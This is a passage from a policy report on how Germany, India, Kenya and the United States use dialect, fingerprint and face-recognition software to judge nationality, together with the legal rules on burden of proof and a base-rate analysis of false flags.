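A face or a fingerprint can link a person to a record, and speech can suggest where they grew up. None of these shows which state regards the person as its national, because that depends on the law and on facts such as who their parents were. A fingerprint match may lead to a file in which an official recorded the wrong nationality, and people on both sides of a border may have the same accent.

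Governments use faces, fingerprints and speech to check nationality, mostly for people who have no papers to hand. Germany's asylum office analyses applicants' speech, and the Indian state of Maharashtra wants its police to do the same to find Bangladeshis. Kenya has refused identity cards to citizens whose fingerprints were in a refugee database, and American immigration agents scan faces in the street. The software produces a match or a score, and officials decide how to act on it.

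### How Germany checks asylum seekers' dialects

In 2017 Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) introduced software to check the claims of asylum seekers who arrived without papers. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research traces the decision to the large number of arrivals in 2015 and 2016 and to the case of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had won protection by pretending to be Syrian. According to the Bundestag's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the tools include a program that transliterates names, another that reads data from applicants' phones, and dialect recognition software now called DIAS.

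The applicant speaks for a couple of minutes, typically describing a picture. DIAS compares the recording with speech samples in known languages and dialects, and gives percentages showing which ones it most resembles. Most of its training data come from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*. Staff can redo a poor recording. Since version 3.1, they no longer have to import the result into the applicant's electronic file by hand (BAMF's *Tutorial DIAS 3.1*, 2022).

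Suppose a woman says she is Syrian and DIAS classifies her speech as Levantine Arabic. That fits her account, but it would also fit a Lebanese or Jordanian speaker. If DIAS classifies her speech as Egyptian Arabic, the caseworker has a reason to doubt her, although she may be a Syrian who grew up in Cairo.

According to figures published in the program's first two years, DIAS identified the wrong dialect roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the time. If it correctly identified the Cairo woman's dialect as Egyptian Arabic, the result would not count as an error, even if the caseworker then wrongly concluded that she was not Syrian. Ozkul (2022), in *BAMF's use of Language and Dialect Identification*, asked the office for its current error rate, and whether applicants could object to a result or request an analysis by a linguist.

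BAMF has since added languages. Mark Liberman, who directs the consortium that supplies most of the data, told AlgorithmWatch that he was sceptical about Farsi, Dari and Pashto, though he is no expert on Persian languages. Farsi, spoken mainly in Iran, and Dari, spoken mainly in Afghanistan, are closely related forms of Persian. A young man whose Afghan parents raised him in Tehran may sound Iranian but have no claim to Iranian nationality.

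When BAMF presented the tools in 2017, officials called them "assistance systems" that prompt caseworkers to question someone more closely (DW's *Refugee agency unveils ID technology*). Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that it has become harder for people to get information about such systems and therefore to challenge them. A wrong result can make a true account look false and lead to someone being denied protection. It doesn't take away anyone's nationality, because the people DIAS assesses are already applying to Germany as foreigners.

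### Maharashtra's tool for Bengali speakers

The information technology department of the Indian state of Maharashtra is developing a speech tool with IIT Bombay, a leading engineering university, for ₹30 million. The tool is supposed to use accent, tone and vocabulary to distinguish Bangladeshis from Bengali speakers from West Bengal, and to identify Rohingya. It would assess people who may well be Indian citizens. In January 2026 Devendra Fadnavis, the chief minister, said the tool was 60 per cent reliable after three months' work and would be "foolproof" in six more months (Gupta, 2026, *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals*).

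Gupta's report does not explain what the 60 per cent measures. If the tool is right about 60 per cent of Indian Bengali speakers, it would wrongly flag 400 out of every 1,000 of them, compared with about 500 if the decision were made by tossing a coin.

Bengali dialects are spoken on both sides of the India-Bangladesh border because they are much older than the border. Bengal was one linguistic region until Partition in 1947, and people in West Bengal's border districts, such as Malda and Murshidabad, still speak much like their neighbours in Bangladesh. *Citizenship at the Altar of Algorithms* (Iram and Hannan, 2026) gives the example of Assam's Barak Valley, where people speak Sylheti, the dialect of Bangladesh's Sylhet district. Millions of people also moved during Partition and the war of 1971. A family that left Sylhet in 1950 may have been Indian ever since and still sound as if it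 came from Sylhet.

Iram and Hannan think such a tool is unlikely to be reliable without an extraordinarily large dataset. Even that could only make it better at recognising dialects. If a labourer from the Barak Valley and one from Sylhet speak the same dialect, no amount of training data will enable the tool to identify which of them is Indian.

An official told reporters that the tool would be an initial screening, after which police would check people's documents. But people whose papers are in order don't need the tool, and those whose papers are missing or contain misspellings could face the same difficulty as Rahim Ali. Fadnavis, however, promised voters that with AI the state would "identify and deport 100% Bangladeshis". On his timetable the tool should have been ready by July 2026, but it is unclear whether police have started using it.

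### Kenya's citizens in the refugee database

Amina Saida was two years old in 2006 when her parents moved into Dadaab, a complex of refugee camps in Kenya near the border with Somalia. When she applied for a national identity card in 2022, officials found her fingerprints in the refugee database. She showed them her parents' Kenyan identity cards. She says the registrar replied that she could not have a card because she was from Somalia. *Stateless at Home* (Okata, 2026) reports that she was still waiting in April 2026.

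The camps opened in 1991 for people fleeing Somalia's civil war. Kenyans of Somali ethnicity who lived nearby also registered as refugees, often during droughts, to get food, medical care and free schooling. Some hoped for resettlement abroad. Many were children when they were registered. Sahal Abdi Amin told the High Court that an uncle had registered him in 2003, when he was eight, and that his father took him home four years later to start school.

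In 2007 UNHCR began fingerprinting everyone in the camps, partly to stop fraud in food distribution. The Kenyan government took control of the fingerprint database in 2016. Haki na Sheria, a human rights organisation in Garissa, estimates that more than 40,000 Kenyans may be in it. Kenyans call this problem "double registration". Those without identity cards cannot vote, open a bank account, register a SIM card or take a formal job.

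In Saida's case the fingerprint match was correct, because she had lived in the camp. But if her parents are Kenyan, the refugee record was wrong about her nationality, since the constitution makes anyone with a Kenyan parent a citizen by birth. A more accurate fingerprint system would still have found that record and led to her refusal.

The government's remedy is vetting, which began in 2015 and resumed in 2019. Committees examine each person's documents and take fingerprints from sponsors who support the claim. The people affected complained that the committees also asked for their grandparents' identity cards and birth certificates, which many could not produce. They said the committees had cleared 14,762 people in Garissa County and either 4,592 or 4,952 in Wajir (the judgment gives both figures). Mercy Mwasaru, the commissioner for refugee affairs, told Okata that the government had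 cleared at least 14,000 people since 2019 and had 26,000 left. At that rate, clearing the rest would take about 13 years.

Haki na Sheria sued in 2021, along with three people whom the state had refused cards. The High Court of Kenya's *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025) records the government's answer that the three had caused their own trouble, since falsely registering as a refugee is a crime, and that it had to make sure only citizens received cards. Mwasaru similarly says that security agencies must take part in the vetting to prevent fraud. Preventing fraud is a fair reason to check people who have not yet been vetted, since real refugees might also claim to be Kenyan, but it doesn't explain why people the committees had cleared still had no cards.

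On 21 January 2025 Justice John Onyiego ruled that Kenyans could not lose citizenship by birth for having registered as refugees, which he said they had done out of desperation. He gave the government 60 days to remove from the refugee database everyone it had cleared, and to give identity documents to Amin and another petitioner. He also ordered it to restart the vetting and report back after six months. But he refused to declare people citizens before they had been vetted. He rejected the complaint that UNHCR had violated their rights by handing over the data, because the petitioners had not proved a specific breach.

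More than a year after the ruling, Adan Gure still had no card, although a committee had vetted him in 2020 and told him it would arrive within three months. Human Rights Watch (2025) describes people in this position as "de facto stateless". "Administrative statelessness" describes Gure's case better, because the government has accepted that he is Kenyan but hasn't given him the card he needs to live as one.

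### Face recognition on American streets

Agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The app became public in June 2025 through a leaked email that told officers to use it on people they could not identify, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches a bank of 200 million images. It can return the person's name, birth date and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation (404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*). Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the government databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images.

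The app can pick the wrong person, or find the right person with an out-of-date status, as SAVE did with naturalised voters. According to Just Futures Law (2026), it shows no further information if it finds nobody, so it can't help a citizen who isn't in the databases.

According to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, ICE officials have nevertheless said that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quotes Thompson's account. Thompson opposes the app and has proposed confining it to ports of entry. If his account is accurate, the rule makes little sense for people born in the United States, because a face match only leads to a file, which may be someone else's.

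The best-documented misidentification happened during a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025. Agents had used another app, Elite, which maps people who have had some contact with the immigration system, including some who later naturalised. An officer photographed a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-. Mobile Fortify returned a "similar person", but the officer was not sure it was her, and a second search returned someone else (Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*). Both names were wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

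ICE took her to a detention centre in Washington state the same day and released her within days. In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that nothing less than fingerprinting would have made her identity certain. He restricted warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon but did not ban the app. The government appealed in April (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*).

Agents have also scanned citizens' faces. 404 Media reports that a man named Gutiérrez told agents he was a US citizen but had no identification on him. They handcuffed him in a car and dropped their suspicion only after photographing his face. In his case, the app correctly confirmed what he had told them. Mother Jones (2026) reports that an officer scanned a driver named Abdullahi, who came from Somalia at 17 and became a citizen in 2016. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue in *Black Migrants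 Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that the unequal effects of such technology often escape scrutiny.

These individual cases do not show how often the app is wrong. A lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago alleges that agents have used it more than 100,000 times, that people cannot refuse, and that the government keeps the images for 15 years, even those of citizens (Biometric Update). Thompson's committee staff say the government put the app into use while still testing it (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*).

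ICE plans to give a similar face-scanning app to local police agencies, possibly more than a thousand of them (Cox, 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). An ACLU lawyer quoted in the article objects that local police have no training in immigration decisions. Some forces already had access by late June (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*).

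### What a mistake does to the person

| Method | What goes wrong | What can happen to the person | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | The dialect is wrong, or it is right but does not match the person's nationality | Doubts about an asylum claim, or a police demand for papers | Documents, or sometimes a linguist |
| Fingerprints | The match is right but the record is wrong | Years without an identity card | Correcting the record and issuing the card |
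| Faces | The match is wrong, or the status is out of date | Handcuffs or detention the same day | Fingerprints for a wrong match, citizenship records for an old status |

Fingerprints identify people far more reliably than a photograph taken in the street, yet Kenya's fingerprint checks have done the most lasting damage to people's citizenship. An agent who doubts a face match can check it by taking fingerprints. The Kenyan registrar already had the fingerprints, and they matched the right person's record, but that record wrongly listed a Kenyan child as a refugee.

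A face match can lead to harm much faster. ICE moved M-J-M-A- to another state within hours, before a court could consider her case. A citizen whom the app wrongly matched to someone with a deportation order would have little time to find a lawyer. Under the rule Thompson describes, showing the agents a birth certificate might not help.

A speech result is harder to rebut than a face match because it may contain no mistake. A citizen from the Barak Valley could prove that software had matched his face to someone else's, but if police stopped him for sounding Sylheti, the software would have classified his speech correctly.

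## What does the law require before someone is treated as a non-citizen?

International law has strict rules for taking away someone's nationality, but far fewer for when an official concludes from a file that the person never had it, as has happened in most cases so far. Courts handle such cases mainly by deciding who has to prove what. European law adds rules on automated decisions, but they do not bind the governments of India or the United States, which run the largest checks.

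### The rules on taking nationality away

Article 15 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to a nationality and forbids states from taking it away arbitrarily. The Declaration is not a treaty, but according to UNHCR's *Guidelines on Statelessness No. 5* (2020), the ban on arbitrary deprivation binds every state. A government may withdraw nationality only if the law clearly allows it, no milder measure would achieve a legitimate aim, and the person gets due process.

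Article 8 of the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness forbids a state to deprive people of their nationality if that would leave them stateless. It makes exceptions for some people who live abroad for long periods and for people who obtained their nationality by fraud. States that reserved the right when they joined may also deprive people of their nationality for serious disloyalty. In all these cases, the person must have a fair hearing before a court or another independent body. Article 9 bans deprivation on racial, ethnic, religious or political grounds, even if the person has a second nationality.

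UNHCR reads these exceptions narrowly. Fraud counts only if the person was dishonest and would not have become a national otherwise. A forged document is not enough to prove fraud, because people who are entitled to a nationality sometimes have no regular way to get papers. For example, an Assamese woman who never went to school and bought a false school certificate may still be the daughter of an Indian citizen.

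A state that relies on a person's other nationality should also get written confirmation from the other country rather than interpret that country's law itself. The Dominican Constitutional Court instead relied on its own reading of Haiti's constitution when it concluded that Juliana Deguis Pierre would not be stateless.

The treaty record for the UN *Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness* (1961) lists 82 parties. Britain ratified it in 1966 but kept the right to remove nationality from naturalised citizens who seriously harm its vital interests. The Dominican Republic signed in December 1961 but has never ratified. India, Bangladesh, Kenya and the United States are not on the list. Of the states behind the three large exclusions, only Britain is bound by the convention, and most Windrush residents were not British citizens when the Home Office acted against them.

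All these countries have, however, joined the UN convention against racial discrimination, under which a person's race, colour, ethnic background or national origin must not affect their right to a nationality. UNHCR says states should also ensure that their practices do not, in effect, mainly target particular minorities. A government that opened citizenship cases based on West Bengal's voter flags would have to address this concern, even though none of the software's rules mentions religion.

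### When officials say the nationality never existed

The Dominican chief justice denied that his court had taken nationality from anyone, because in his view the people affected had never been Dominican by birth. An Indian tribunal likewise treats its ruling as a finding about a person's existing status. On this view, the 1961 Convention does not apply because there was no nationality to withdraw.

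Someone who lied to obtain citizenship is entitled to a fair hearing under Article 8 if losing it would leave them stateless, but someone who told the truth may get no such hearing if officials describe their decades-old birth registration as a mistake.

Officials have a reasonable argument that a state must be able to reopen some cases. Registrars make errors and some applicants deceive them, and if no entry could be corrected, a clerk's mistake could make someone a citizen.

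UNHCR applies the ban on arbitrary deprivation to anyone "who was once considered to be a citizen" and whom the state arbitrarily stops treating as one, even without a formal decision. Repeatedly refusing to issue or renew someone's documents without explanation can amount to deprivation, as can confiscating their identity papers and telling them they are not a national. Deguis fits this description, and the Inter-American Court took a similar view of people in her position. Rahim Ali, whom officials had put on the voter rolls in 1985 and again in 1997, arguably fits it too.

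The guidelines are UNHCR's interpretation, and a government can disagree with them. They also give less help to people whom the state never recorded, such as the Dominicans of Group B, who cannot point to a time when officials treated them as citizens. UNHCR says that a state must not arbitrarily prevent someone from obtaining a nationality, for example by discriminating. But the person then has to show that the refusal was arbitrary, often with few documents.

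### India's burden of proof

Section 9 of India's Foreigners Act of 1946 required anyone whose status came into question to prove that they were not a foreigner, regardless of the ordinary law of evidence. Parliament replaced the Act in 2025 but kept the rule in almost the same words, as Union of India's *Section 16 in The Immigration and Foreigners Act, 2025* (2025) shows. The new Act came into force on 1 September 2025, according to SCC Online's *Foreigners Act 2025*.

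The Supreme Court explained the rule in 2005 by saying that people know when and where they were born and who their parents are, whereas the state would find it almost impossible to prove these things first. Officials can check the details once someone provides them. This reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because people know the facts of their own birth only from relatives, and the best proof is usually in registers that the government wrote and keeps.

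In Rahim Ali's case the Supreme Court of India held that officials cannot "pick a person at random", say that they suspect him, and leave him to prove otherwise. They must first have some material that gives them reason to suspect him, and must share it with him. The police had named the village in Bangladesh that Ali supposedly came from, so they should have been able to say how they knew, but they did not do so in either round of the tribunal's proceedings. The order that governed the tribunals entitled Ali to a copy of the "main grounds" against him, and the judges held that a bare allegation is not a ground.

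The threshold is low. Officials do not have to prove at the start that their material is true or even reliable, because the tribunal weighs it later. Once they meet this threshold, the burden of proof passes to the person. The judges presented this as consistent with older decisions, including a 1961 ruling in which five judges placed the burden on the individual.

In one passage, the court went further and called the consequences of being declared a foreigner penal and severe. It said that such a declaration presupposes material that proves the person is not Indian and identifies the country they came from. If tribunals took that literally, little would remain of the rule that individuals must prove they are not foreigners. But in July 2026 the court said that the statutory burden still applies in full, which gives tribunals a reason not to read the passage literally.

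In *Sabitri Dey @ Swasthi Dey and Others v. Union of India* (2026), the Supreme Court of India considered the cases of people whom tribunals had declared foreigners in their absence. In the lead case, a tribunal had ruled in 1997 against a couple and their two children after the father received the notice and nobody appeared. The court held that absence does not prove the allegation. The tribunal must still check that the notice arrived and disclosed the main grounds, decide whether the police evidence could support the conclusion, and give reasons. The judges also pointed out that the constitution guarantees equality and fair procedure to everyone in India, including people whose citizenship is in dispute.

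Both rulings make it harder for officials to win a case solely because someone's documents are inconsistent. The 2024 judgment treated small differences in spelling and dates as minor. The Supreme Court of India had considered a similar problem in *Sirajul Hoque v. The State of Assam & Ors* (2019), where a tribunal had declared a man a foreigner because some papers called his grandfather Kefatullah and others Kematullah. The court noted that the names of his father and great-grandfather were the same throughout.

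The 2024 and 2026 judgments both interpret the 1964 order on tribunals, which the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Immigration and Foreigners Order, 2025* (2025) has replaced. The duty to share material should remain, because the court also based it on natural justice, which applies even where a statute does not mention it.

But another part of the new order tells the authorities to hold a "suspected illegal migrant" in a holding centre or camp pending deportation, and the paragraph that sets out this procedure does not mention a tribunal. If the person has no passport, officials ask the embassy of the country concerned to verify their nationality. An Indian citizen whom police mistook for a Bangladeshi could therefore wait in a camp until Bangladesh replied that it had no record of him.

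### Other answers to the same question

Anudo Ochieng Anudo had a Tanzanian birth certificate and passport. According to Citizenship Rights in Africa's *African Court Decides First Case on Right to a Nationality*, after he applied for a marriage licence, immigration officials decided that his papers rested on fake documents, and he was arrested, beaten and deported to Kenya. Kenya found that he had no right to be there either and sent him back. He ended up living in the no man's land between the two countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Anudo Ochieng Anudo v United Republic of Tanzania*.

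In *The Matter of Anudo Ochieng Anudo v. United Republic of Tanzania* (2018), the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that Tanzania had to prove that Anudo was not a citizen, because he had held Tanzanian nationality since birth based on documents that Tanzania itself had issued. Under this rule, Deguis could have relied on her birth certificate, and the Dominican state would have had to prove that her parents were in transit.

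The rule protects only people who already have papers. The same court later heard the case of a man who had less evidence and whose nationality Tanzania disputed. LiveLaw's *Proving Citizenship* explains that the court placed the burden of proof first on whoever makes the claim, then shifted it to the other side. In practice, someone without a birth certificate can start with witnesses and family records, and the government then has to answer them.

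American law sets a very high standard of proof, but only for some decisions. To take citizenship from a naturalised person, the government must go to court and prove by "clear, unequivocal, and convincing" evidence that they obtained it unlawfully, a standard the Supreme Court set in 1943 in *Schneiderman v. United States*. In deportation cases, the government must also prove that the person is a foreigner, but proof that they were born abroad can shift the burden to them.

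The protections against denaturalisation do not help a voter whom SAVE has flagged, because removal from a voter roll is not a loss of citizenship. An old Social Security entry is unlikely to lead to denaturalisation for the nurse from the Philippines who naturalised in 2015, but it can still lead to her removal from the voter roll.

Britain's Immigration Act 1971, the law that gave Windrush residents their right to stay, requires anyone who claims to be a British citizen to prove it. This is close to the Indian rule, and it left British citizens without documents in a weak position when a caseworker doubted their citizenship.

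UNHCR's 2014 handbook proposes that applicants and examiners share the work of establishing whether someone is stateless. Applicants should tell the truth and provide the evidence they have, and the examiner should look for the rest, including by asking foreign governments. The applicant needs to establish the claim only to a "reasonable degree". This procedure is for recognising stateless people and does not settle disputes over citizenship, but the Home Office's Windrush taskforce took a similar approach when it asked other departments for applicants' records.

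These rules matter most when the evidence has disappeared, because the side that bears the burden then loses.

| Rule | Who has to prove what | If no useful records survive |
|---|---|---|
| Indian tribunals | Officials show a basis for suspicion, then the person proves they are not a foreigner | The person is a foreigner, if officials had some basis for suspicion |
| African Court in Anudo's case | The state disproves a nationality that its own documents show | A person with state-issued papers stays a national |
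| US denaturalisation | The government proves its case to a very high standard | The person stays a citizen |
| British Immigration Act | The person proves British citizenship | Officials can treat the person as foreign |
| UNHCR on recognising stateless people | The person and the examiner gather evidence together | The examiner can rely on credible testimony |

### Is a flag evidence?

Whether a flag is evidence that someone is a foreigner depends on what triggered it. SAVE may flag someone because a government record lists them as a foreigner, which is evidence, though perhaps out of date. India's election software may flag someone because two entries disagree or because a family looks too large, and neither is evidence of where the person was born.

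The software flagged Sheikh Karim's youngest son because of his father's age. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 reasoning, officials need material that gives them grounds to think someone is a foreigner. The flag gives them no such grounds, so it should not be enough to open a tribunal case against him or make him prove his citizenship. The court has not ruled on this point, which is pressing because its May 2026 order requires doubtful voters to be referred to the citizenship authority.

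The nurse's flag would probably meet India's low threshold for opening a case, but it should fail at the decision stage because an entry from 2005 shows only that she was a foreigner in 2005. A tribunal applying the 2026 ruling would have to ask whether the material could support the conclusion that she is a foreigner now.

An automated flag is still only one piece of evidence after an officer signs the notice that the software printed and a tribunal cites that notice. American law addresses this problem for federal benefits. Since 1988, agencies have generally had to verify a computer match independently, and give the person notice and a chance to contest it, before cutting off payments. It is unclear whether voters have the same protection.

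To answer a flag, people need to see why the software raised it. Karim's family would need to see the scanned page of the 2002 roll, the software's transcription of it, the entry the software compared it with, and the rule that the two entries failed. A daughter could then point out that "Sk" is short for "Sheikh". If the software used a score that nobody can break down, as EnsembleLink does, officials could at least show her the two records and let her explain the difference.

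The Supreme Court has imposed a duty to share material, but only in proceedings before a tribunal. Voters called to hearings in West Bengal often could not find out which rule they had broken, and the people left off Assam's register still have not been given reasons. UNHCR's standard is that anyone losing a nationality must know enough about the state's case to challenge it and receive written reasons in a language they understand. Without that information, UNHCR says, they have not had the hearing the 1961 Convention requires.

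### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A country can authorise such decisions by law but must then provide safeguards. Governments can usually argue that the article does not apply because an official made the final decision.

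In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice weakened that reply. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The American official in charge of SAVE defends it as SCHUFA defended its score, saying that it only supplies information. The EU court's answer would depend on what officials do with the result. Germany's dialect software is an aid if caseworkers regularly override it, but it may in effect determine the outcome if they almost always reject applicants whose speech does not fit. A court would need to know how often caseworkers depart from the result.

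In February 2025 the same court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the system actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. In a citizenship case, that would mean telling someone which records the system compared and which details counted against them.

Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but loosened those on automated decisions in a 2025 Act. An exemption also lets the Home Office withhold personal data if disclosing it would be likely to prejudice immigration control. Someone officials wrongly class as an immigrant can therefore find it harder to see the file that would show the mistake.

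The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets stricter requirements, including human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy testing, for uses it lists as high-risk. The list covers AI that helps officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, including by assessing how reliable the evidence is, but it does not mention citizenship. Germany's dialect software is probably on the list, but a program that helped a German office decide whether a resident was already a citizen would not be, unless it fell under another heading, such as the one for tools that help judges research and apply the law.

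The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the five rules in India's election software would not count as AI. A system that only prepares a file for an official can also be exempt from the high-risk duties, unless it profiles people.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses, to December 2027 at the latest. The dates make little difference to citizenship decisions, because most of the software that officials might use for them is not on the list. A person in the EU who wanted to challenge that software would have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

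## How accurate would a citizenship check have to be?

Fair rules of evidence help people who reach a hearing, but officials increasingly use software to choose who has to attend one. When nearly everyone checked is a citizen, a program can correctly identify 99% of citizens and still flag more citizens than non-citizens. The accuracy a check needs depends on how rare non-citizens are, how many records each claim passes through, and what officials do to the people it flags.

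### Why most of the flags can be wrong

Three numbers determine how far an official can trust a flag. One is the proportion of non-citizens among the people checked, *p*. Another is the detection rate, *d*, the share of those non-citizens whom the program flags. The last is the wrong-flag rate, *w*, the share of citizens it flags by mistake. The program correctly flags *p* × *d* of everyone it checks and wrongly flags (1 − *p*) × *w*, so:

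share of flags that are right = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *w*)

Suppose a government checks 10 million people, of whom 1 per cent are non-citizens. Its program catches 95 per cent of the non-citizens and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the citizens. It therefore flags 95,000 of the 100,000 non-citizens and 99,000 of the 9.9 million citizens, so slightly more than half of the people flagged are citizens.

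The same program does much better or worse when the proportion of non-citizens changes.

| Non-citizens among 10 million people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (10%) | 950,000 | 90,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 (1%) | 95,000 | 99,000 | 49% |
| 10,000 (0.1%) | 9,500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 260 (Utah's rate) | 247 | About 100,000 | 0.2% |

The last row uses the rate from the Utah audit that Friedman and Orey cite, which found 52 certain or likely non-citizens among more than 2 million voters.

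Even if the program caught every non-citizen in the 1 per cent case, the share of correct flags would rise only from 49 to 50 per cent. Cutting the wrong-flag rate to 0.1 per cent would instead raise that share to 91 per cent. For 95 per cent of flags to be correct, the program could wrongly flag only about one citizen in 2,000.

SAVE's wrong-flag rate is far lower than this. If 22 per cent of the 10,000 people in DHS's January referrals were citizens, SAVE wrongly flagged about 2,200 of 49.5 million voters, or 0.004 per cent. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples. The March totals give about twice that rate.

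Texas checked 18 million voters and flagged 2,724, of whom 578 had shown that they were citizens, according to a state announcement quoted by Raw Story. At least 21 per cent of the flags were therefore wrong, and at least 0.003 per cent of the voters were wrongly flagged. *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the state referred 117 others for investigation, which leaves about 2,000 people in neither group. Some are probably non-citizens who never voted. If all 2,000 were citizens, SAVE would have wrongly flagged only one in 7,000 of the voters checked, but 96 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

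Protect Democracy's *DOGE and state voter rolls* applies similar reasoning to an early search by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit. DOGE announced 57 referrals for illegal voting among 5 million immigrants with Social Security numbers. A good DNA test gives a false positive about once in 100,000 tries, which would produce 50 wrong results among 5 million people. A records search is not a DNA test, so the comparison does not show that any of the 57 was innocent. But even an excellent method could produce most of its hits by mistake when it finds so few people among millions.

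### What the program treats as suspicious

SAVE's wrong-flag rate is low largely because it starts from a government record that lists someone as foreign. Flagging everyone whose record is missing or inconsistent produces far more mistakes. From January 2010, American states could check the citizenship of applicants for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, against Social Security records. *New Citizenship Documentation Option for Medicaid and Chip Is Up and Running*, published by the Washington think tank CBPP, reports that 94 per cent of the first 4.9 million inquiries confirmed citizenship.

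Most of the other 6 per cent were probably citizens too, since states had found almost no ineligible immigrants when they demanded papers from applicants. In one Alabama batch, 110 of 3,500 records failed to match, many of them for babies who did not yet have a Social Security number. If officials had flagged every failed match, the wrong-flag rate could have been close to 6 per cent, more than 1,000 times the estimate for SAVE.

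India's election software searched for unusual records and flagged about one voter in six in West Bengal. If four in five of those flags were wrong, it wrongly flagged about one voter in seven. Christen and Schnell write that, in decades of experience with administrative data, most unusual patterns in large databases have turned out to be data errors. A program that searches for oddities is therefore likely to find mostly bad records.

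### Errors along a family line

Small failure rates add up along a family line, as they do across a series of checks. If officials find each genuine link 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an applicant who needs three links has a 94.1 per cent chance of success (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98). Among 33 million such genuine applicants, the other 5.9 per cent, about 1.9 million people, would fail.

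The calculation shows that a register could exclude this many people even if no non-citizens had applied. It does not explain why Assam's final list left out the same number, because nobody has measured how often links failed there. If officials had found each link 99 per cent of the time, the calculation would give about 1 million exclusions, and at 97 per cent, 2.9 million.

When errors are rare, the share of genuine applicants lost is roughly the number of links multiplied by the failure rate of each. To lose no more than one genuine applicant in 1,000 over three links, officials could miss only about one link in 3,000. In the simulated German census, the linkage program missed about one true match in 140 under good conditions. At that rate, a check with three links would lose about 690,000 of 33 million applicants.

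The 690,000 people affected would include groups of relatives excluded by the same mistake. If Solimuddin had three children, each with four children of their own, all twelve grandchildren would depend on his entry on the old roll. Each set of four siblings would also depend on the document that names Solimuddin as their parent's father, and each grandchild would need their own birth certificate. A mistake on one birth certificate would exclude one grandchild, a mistake in a parent's document would exclude four, and a misread roll entry would exclude all twelve.

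At a 2 per cent failure rate, each grandchild still has a 5.9 per cent chance of exclusion. The chance of all twelve failing together is about 2 per cent because they share an ancestor; if every failure were independent, it would be practically zero. If all twelve fail, the family has no recognised relative whose papers could support the others, and the next generation may inherit the problem. However, correcting Solimuddin's entry could clear all twelve at once if officials apply the correction to everyone who relies on it.

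### Setting a threshold from the cost of mistakes

An official who acts on a flag may harm a citizen, and one who ignores it may miss a non-citizen. Let *q* be the probability that the flagged person is a non-citizen, and suppose that harming a citizen is *r* times as bad as missing a non-citizen. The expected harm is *r* × (1 − *q*) from acting and *q* from ignoring the flag. Acting is better only if *q* is greater than *r* ÷ (*r* + 1).

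The table applies this rule to the 10-million-person example, where 49 per cent of the flags are right, and to SAVE, where at most 78 per cent are.

| Harm to a citizen compared with missing a non-citizen | Probability needed before acting | Enough at 49%? | Enough at 78%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth as bad | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Equally bad | 50% | No | Yes |
| 3 times as bad | 75% | No | Yes |
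| 10 times as bad | 91% | No | No |
| 100 times as bad | 99% | No | No |
| 1,000 times as bad | 99.9% | No | No |

The first row might describe a clerk rereading a file, which barely affects the citizen, and the last might describe a decision that leaves someone stateless. Anyone who removes a voter based only on a SAVE flag is assuming that wrongly removing a citizen is less than about 3.5 times as bad as leaving a non-citizen on the roll.

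Louisiana's figures allow a crude test of that assumption. According to *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, SAVE flagged 403 registered voters there, 83 of whom had voted at least once since the 1980s. About two-thirds of all the state's registered voters voted in 2024 alone. A wrongly removed citizen is therefore more than three times as likely to lose a vote in one presidential election as a flagged person is to have cast one in four decades. If an unlawful vote and a lost lawful vote are equally bad, wrongly removing a citizen does more than three times the expected harm of leaving a noncitizen on the roll, even without counting the trouble of getting back on the roll or the risk of a criminal inquiry.

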